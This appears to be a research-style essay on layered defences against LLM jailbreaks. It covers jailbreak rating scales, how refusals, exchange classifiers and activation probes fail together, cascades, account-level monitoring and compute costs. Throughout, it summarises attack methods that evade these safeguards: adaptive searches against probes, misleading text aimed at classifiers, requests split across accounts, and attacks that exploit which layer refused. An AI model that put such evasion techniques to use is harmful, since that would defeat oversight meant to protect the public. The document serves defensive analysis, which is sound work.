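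In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can find the technique. The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, the level is 0 whatever the other scores are.

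The baseline changes with the tools available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum followed in November 2026 with its own draft framework, which uses four similar scores, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes them as strikingly close to Anthropic's. Two measure how serious a jailbreak is, and two measure how likely someone is to find and use it. The score for capability gain again matters most, because it limits how much the other scores can change the result. To get the top score for scope, a jailbreak must work for at least two unrelated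 kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

A common scale should help developers and governments decide which findings are urgent. But it rates consequences, so it can't measure how well a set of safeguards works. A jailbreak that gets past the refusals and every classifier rates 0 if a weaker model would have given the same answer. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would rate 0 for that reason. The same jailbreak could also rate lower each year, with no change to the safeguards, because other models had become more capable.

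Someone also has to judge the gain in capability. The developer is usually best placed to test it but has the most to lose from a high rating. Outside testers could check the scores only if the developer lets them compare the jailbroken model with a version without safeguards.

### Why bounties rarely show correlation

Working out φ takes both layers' verdicts on every attempt, but a bounty normally records only whether the attacker got a harmful answer.

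Testing a layered system doesn't show how every layer would have handled a prompt. If an input classifier blocks the prompt, the guarded model never replies, so nobody learns whether it would have refused. If the model refuses, an output classifier receives only the refusal, which contains nothing harmful to flag. A developer can fill these gaps by rerunning the same prompts with some layers switched off, but an outside tester usually can't.

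Sharma and colleagues came close to measuring whether refusals and classifiers fail under the same jailbreaks in 2025. Out of every 1,000 prompts in their sample, about 160 succeeded against the model without safety training, 140 against the model trained to refuse, and 5 against the full system, which adds classifiers. The refusals therefore stopped 20 of the 160 attacks. The paper gives no figure for the classifiers around a model without refusal training, so we don't know how many of those 20 they would also have stopped.

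If the classifiers would have stopped all 20 attacks that the refusals stopped, every attack that got past the classifiers also got past the refusals, and φ is 0.07, the highest value these figures allow. If the classifiers would have stopped none of the 20, φ is −0.88, and each layer stops almost everything the other misses. The first case is close to independence, under which about one of the 20 would get past the classifiers. Without that extra run, the published results rule out little except a strong positive correlation, and they rule that out only because the refusals stopped so few attacks.

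Testers' reports are limited evidence on whether refusals and classifiers fail together, because they describe only attacks that worked. An attempt that gets past the refusals but is stopped by the classifier earns no bounty. Such attempts are the best evidence that the second layer adds something, and the developer has them in its logs. Anthropic collected roughly 1.7 million queries over its four later systems. A table showing how many the model refused, how many each classifier flagged and how many both would have stopped would be better evidence about joint failure than the 21 vulnerabilities.

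Developers have a good reason not to tell attackers during an attack which layer blocked them. McKenzie and colleagues' strongest attack on their own pipeline depended on that information. But totals for each layer, published after a programme ends, would be much less useful to an attacker because they wouldn't show what happened to any particular prompt.

The Fable 5 case has the same gap. Moussouris reports that the model "refused" the security review, but users see nearly the same thing when a classifier blocks a request as when the model declines it. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which shows where the company could make a repair quickly, but not whether the model's own training had enabled it to detect anything wrong with the request to fix the code.

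## Making layers fail on different inputs, and what it costs

A classifier can catch jailbreaks that the guarded model fails to refuse only if it has information the model lacks or uses the same information in a different way. Designers have tried training classifiers differently and giving them more of the conversation, the model's internal activations, and a record of each account's past activity.

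### Reading the reply beside its prompt

Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then updates the score with each batch of tokens the model writes. The system keeps its computations on the prompt in memory, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each batch.

Checking the reply together with its prompt exposes disguised replies. It also helps against split requests, because the pieces often resemble a cipher once the guarded model reassembles them. The researchers gave their standard input classifier the reply as well as the prompt, so they didn't need to train a new one. Cai and colleagues describe the same effect in Llama Guard 2, which can pass a prompt as safe and then flag it when given the reply too.

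But going from two classifiers to one also removes a layer. An exchange classifier reads the attacker's words when it judges the reply, which the old output classifier never did. An automated search got past Anthropic's exchange classifier in at least 92% of cases, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that it exploits this exposure by adding text that misleads the classifier but that the guarded model can ignore. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could keep an output classifier beside the exchange classifier for defence in depth, but they tested the simpler system.

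The case for exchange classifiers rests more on this mechanism than on the bounty results. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities at about half the old system's rate, but that rate is based on only two finds. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in the new system's favor would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Averaging a probe with a text classifier

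An activation probe uses the guarded model's internal activations, which no text classifier has. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* computes a weighted sum of the activations from every layer, with learned weights. It smooths its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't get a whole exchange blocked.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the probe with a text classifier by averaging their scores:

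*z* = α*z*(probe) + (1 − α)*z*(classifier).

Each *z* is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a large positive logit means near certainty. The system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses α = 0.55.

Unlike a veto stack, an average can block an exchange that neither layer would have blocked alone, because two moderate suspicions can add up to a strong one. How much this helps depends on how similar the layers' errors are. Suppose that each layer's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and on 4 for harmful ones. (This makes each layer very good, with an AUROC of 0.998.) With thresholds that allow 0.1% false refusals, the miss rates are:

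| Arrangement | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| One layer | 18% |
| Average of two layers, unrelated errors | 0.5% |
| Average of two layers, errors correlated at 0.5 | 6% |
| Average of two layers, errors correlated at 0.9 | 16% |

Here, a layer's error on an exchange is the difference between its score and its average score for that kind of exchange. Averaging the scores of two text classifiers helps little if they make similar errors, but adding a probe that makes different errors could help much more.

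Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The researchers compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, a small one built from Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one built from a model a third the size. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

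Alone, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, better than the extra-small classifier and nearly as good as the small one. Averaging the probe with the small classifier did substantially better than either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only a little, although it used more computation.

The researchers chose α for each pair by minimising attack success on the same exchanges they used for the test, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. This probably matters little for the probe, since equal weights did almost as well. A bigger problem is that the attacks were fixed, so nobody had tried to beat the combination. If the red-teamers had been working against text classifiers, as in Anthropic's earlier bounties, their attacks might also have been harder for text classifiers to detect than for a probe.

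### Correlated scores are not correlated misses

To explain the result, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the layers ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking had a lower Spearman correlation with the small classifier's ranking than the two text classifiers' rankings had with each other (the correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones). They conclude that the probe picks up complementary signals, even though it was trained on labels from another text classifier.

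This is reasonable evidence that the probe adds information, but it doesn't show that the two layers miss different attacks. A good classifier catches nearly everything in a test like this, so the rank correlation comes mostly from attacks that both layers caught. Suppose two classifiers each rank 100 harmful exchanges by how suspicious they seem and miss the two they rank lowest. If their rankings are identical except that the bottom two swap places with the next two, the rank correlation is 0.9999, but they share no misses. If they instead agree on the bottom two and rank the other 98 at random, they miss the same two exchanges even though the correlation is only about 0.06.

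Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, provide separate evidence from Google DeepMind. They compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary language models that they had instructed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. All of these monitors read only prompts. The probe they selected for further tests and the Flash model had different weaknesses:

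| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that escalate over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that a language model rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

They then built a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. Flash may have done better in the last two rows partly because it applied a stricter standard. It flagged 14% of harmless security questions, while the probe flagged 7%. The table gives the miss rates for Flash and the probe separately, so we can't tell how many stories got past both.

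### Probes against an attacker who searches

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking the model into a harmful reply. Published attacks on probes give less reason for confidence. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an attack that took the probe into account got past it every time on Vicuna.

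*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) repeatedly attacked a probe and retrained it on every attack so far. After 70 rounds, the attacker was still finding new activations that got past the probe and jailbroke the model. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that check the start of a model's reply. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack that only delayed the harmful part. It caught 65% of the attacks found by searching for low probe scores, and 30% of the attacks in that search succeeded. On a Mistral model, the probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

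The attacker in the 70-round contest could work directly on the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot can't do. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) notes the same limitation in earlier research generally and examines how easily probes fail when the attacker can only send text. Kramár and colleagues report that their own probes don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Hiding the scores may not be enough either. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that defeats deployed classifiers using only whether they flagged each attempt.

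An average is also more fragile than a veto stack if an attacker can defeat one of its members. In the bell-curve example, suppose a search lowers the probe's scores on harmful exchanges to those of harmless ones but doesn't change the text classifier's scores. The average then misses 60% of attacks, up from 0.5%. A veto stack with the same false-refusal limit misses 24%, because the classifier can still block an exchange when the probe's score is low.

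Anthropic's design depends on the probe even more, because the probe also selects which exchanges go to the text classifier. If an attack made harmful exchanges look like ordinary traffic to the probe, about 94.5% of them would never reach the text classifier. The bounty on this system found only one high-risk vulnerability, so the probe is not that easy to fool. But the gain from averaging was measured on fixed attacks, so it is a poor predictor of how the system would perform against an attacker who focuses on the probe.

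### Different data, base models and rules

Developers could also train two classifiers to make different mistakes. Anthropic came closest to testing this with its pair of text classifiers, which had different base models but similar training data. The modest gain from averaging them suggests that changing the base model isn't enough, at least when one company built both. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* found much the same for judges from different companies, but a list of fixed rules overlapped with them much less.

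*GuardNet* (2026) shows that more varied training data improves a single detector. An early version did well on data like its training set, but its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was only 0.46 on an outside set. Broader data helped it generalise, while stronger measures against overfitting and further training each added less than 0.05. This doesn't show whether two detectors trained on different data would miss different attacks. Broader data could make their misses more alike if both end up missing only the hardest attacks.

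Changing a classifier's written instructions had little effect in two studies, though neither looked at joint failure. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gave a guard model the benchmark's own list of policies, which raised its AUROC by 0.015 on harmful tasks split into parts but did not raise it on prompt injection. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other sets of instructions for their language-model classifiers and saw no significant improvement. If a classifier interprets "harmful" in much the same way whatever its instructions, two copies with different instructions will probably miss many of the same attacks.

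How a classifier combines evidence across a text can matter more than which model it is built on. Kramár and colleagues trained two simple probes in the same way but combined their token scores differently. One averaged the scores over the whole prompt and missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The other took the highest running average and missed only 1.7%, but it flagged nearly 14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the first. A designer who wants layers with different weaknesses might therefore gain more by varying how they combine evidence than by varying the underlying model.

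None of these studies tests two differently trained classifiers on the same attacks and counts the misses they share. A useful test would also hold the total false-refusal rate fixed and let an attacker adapt to both classifiers.

### Looking beyond one exchange

A monitor that watches a whole account can detect attacks that no single message reveals, such as the mustard recipe split across several messages. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested attackers who split harmful questions into harmless-looking ones. Detectors that judged each prompt separately struggled to catch these attacks, while monitors that kept a history showed promise. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* found that history helped all nine models it tested both with and without it. One Gemma model's AUROC rose from 0.909 when it saw single messages to 0.961 when it saw everything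 so far, meaning that it misranked about 4% of pairs of harmful and harmless examples instead of 9%. However, this second benchmark is synthetic and takes its harmful requests from the same data as the earlier work that established the effect, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

Account monitoring can also help against ordinary jailbreaks, because an attacker usually fails many times before succeeding. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports that its attack is hard to stop in any single exchange but sets off many flags while the attacker develops it, and recommends monitoring batches of requests.

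Suppose a service suspends any account with five blocked requests in a month. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests that month, each with a 0.05% chance of being wrongly blocked, has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of suspension. An attacker whose requests each have a 5% chance of succeeding and are otherwise blocked has a 23% chance of succeeding before suspension. Without the rule, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 tries. The rule works without a better classifier because it depends on the number of blocked requests, not the content of any one message.

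In practice the rule would be less fair than this suggests, because wrongful blocks aren't spread evenly. A toxicologist may be blocked every week, while a novelist never is. An attacker can also open new accounts, and with a 23% chance of success on each would need four or five on average. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies the harder case in which attackers pool answers from several accounts outside the service. The provider may notice that the accounts' questions are related, but it can't tell from the questions whether the accounts belong to one group or to unrelated users. Strong identity checks help with this, but they reduce privacy and limit access for people who can't or won't prove who they are.

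Limiting the number of requests helps most against attacks that need many tries. In Luo and Han's tests, both Vicuna and Claude Sonnet 4 answered fewer plain harmful questions with five tries than with 80. A limit helps much less against someone who already has a working jailbreak. FAR.AI's 33% attack was close to that case, because the researchers had developed it mainly on other models.

Rapid patching can fix such a jailbreak after somebody reports it. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5 within weeks, but a patch responds to one known technique. The 70 rounds of retraining described above amount to 70 patches in a row, and the attacker, who had unusual access, still found a way through. Patching is most useful when new jailbreaks take longer to find than to fix.

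### Not revealing which layer refused

Because FAR.AI's strongest attack depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to give refusals from every layer the same format and response time. They also recommend keeping the models used as filters strictly separate from publicly available models, which attackers could otherwise practise on.

An input classifier can reject a prompt almost at once, while the model needs time to write a refusal, so making refusals uniform means delaying the faster answer. An output or exchange classifier that works while the reply appears on screen is harder still to hide, because a recipe that breaks off in the middle shows that something other than the model's own refusal stopped it. The developer could hold back the whole reply until the check is complete, but then every user has to wait.

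Hiding the reason for a refusal also leaves harmless users unable to tell whether to reword a question or give up. The attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* needed only a yes or no, so uniform refusals can slow a capable attacker but can't rule out an attack.

### Sharing a false-refusal limit

Because false refusals add up, two layers that share a limit of 0.1% and wrongly flag different requests get only 0.05% each.

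With the bell curves from the earlier example, each layer's miss rate then rises from 18% to 24%. If the layers' misses are independent, only 5.7% of attempts get past both, which is much better than the 18% that get past a single layer. If both miss the same attempts, 24% get through, and the developer would have done better with one layer. One layer and two layers perform equally well when φ is about 0.68. With five layers, each gets a limit of 0.02% and misses 32% of attempts.

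Alotaibi and Ahmed's rule that a correlated layer is still worth having therefore holds only if the developer leaves the existing thresholds unchanged. If total false refusals are capped, the new layer's false refusals reduce the number allowed for the existing layers.

Layers that wrongly flag the same harmless requests can each have a larger share of the limit on false refusals. The false refusals of the seven safeguards around Vicuna did overlap when the researchers tested them separately, and Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a diverse safeguard adds more false refusals to the total. Ideally, two layers would miss different attacks but make the same mistakes on harmless text. That combination may be hard to find, because layers that detect different signs of harm will also wrongly flag different harmless requests. Anthropic's probe, for instance, flagged more harmless scientific requests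 than its text classifiers did.

### Computing cost

Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues compare their four systems with their own version of that design:

| System | Computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
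| Cascade with activation probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier costs 50% more to run because a larger model now reads the replies. Only part of the cascade's saving comes from the cascade itself, because more efficient software and a newer model also cut the cost of running the second-stage classifier to a third.

In the two-stage cascade, a model that costs a third as much as Haiku 4.5 checks all traffic, and Haiku 4.5 checks about a tenth of it. Together they cost 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running Haiku 4.5 on everything. A probe costs almost nothing to run. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe of this kind needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With the probe as the first stage, Haiku 4.5 checks 5.5% of exchanges and accounts for nearly the whole cost, which is therefore about an eighth of the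 earlier cascade's.

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher if the system guarded a smaller model, because the classifier would cost the same but the model would cost less to serve.

Almost all of this saving comes from not running the text classifier on most exchanges. If Anthropic ran it on every exchange, an attacker who got past the probe would still have to get past the classifier. But the classifier would then process about eighteen times as much traffic, adding roughly 15% to 20% to the cost of serving Opus 4 instead of 1%.
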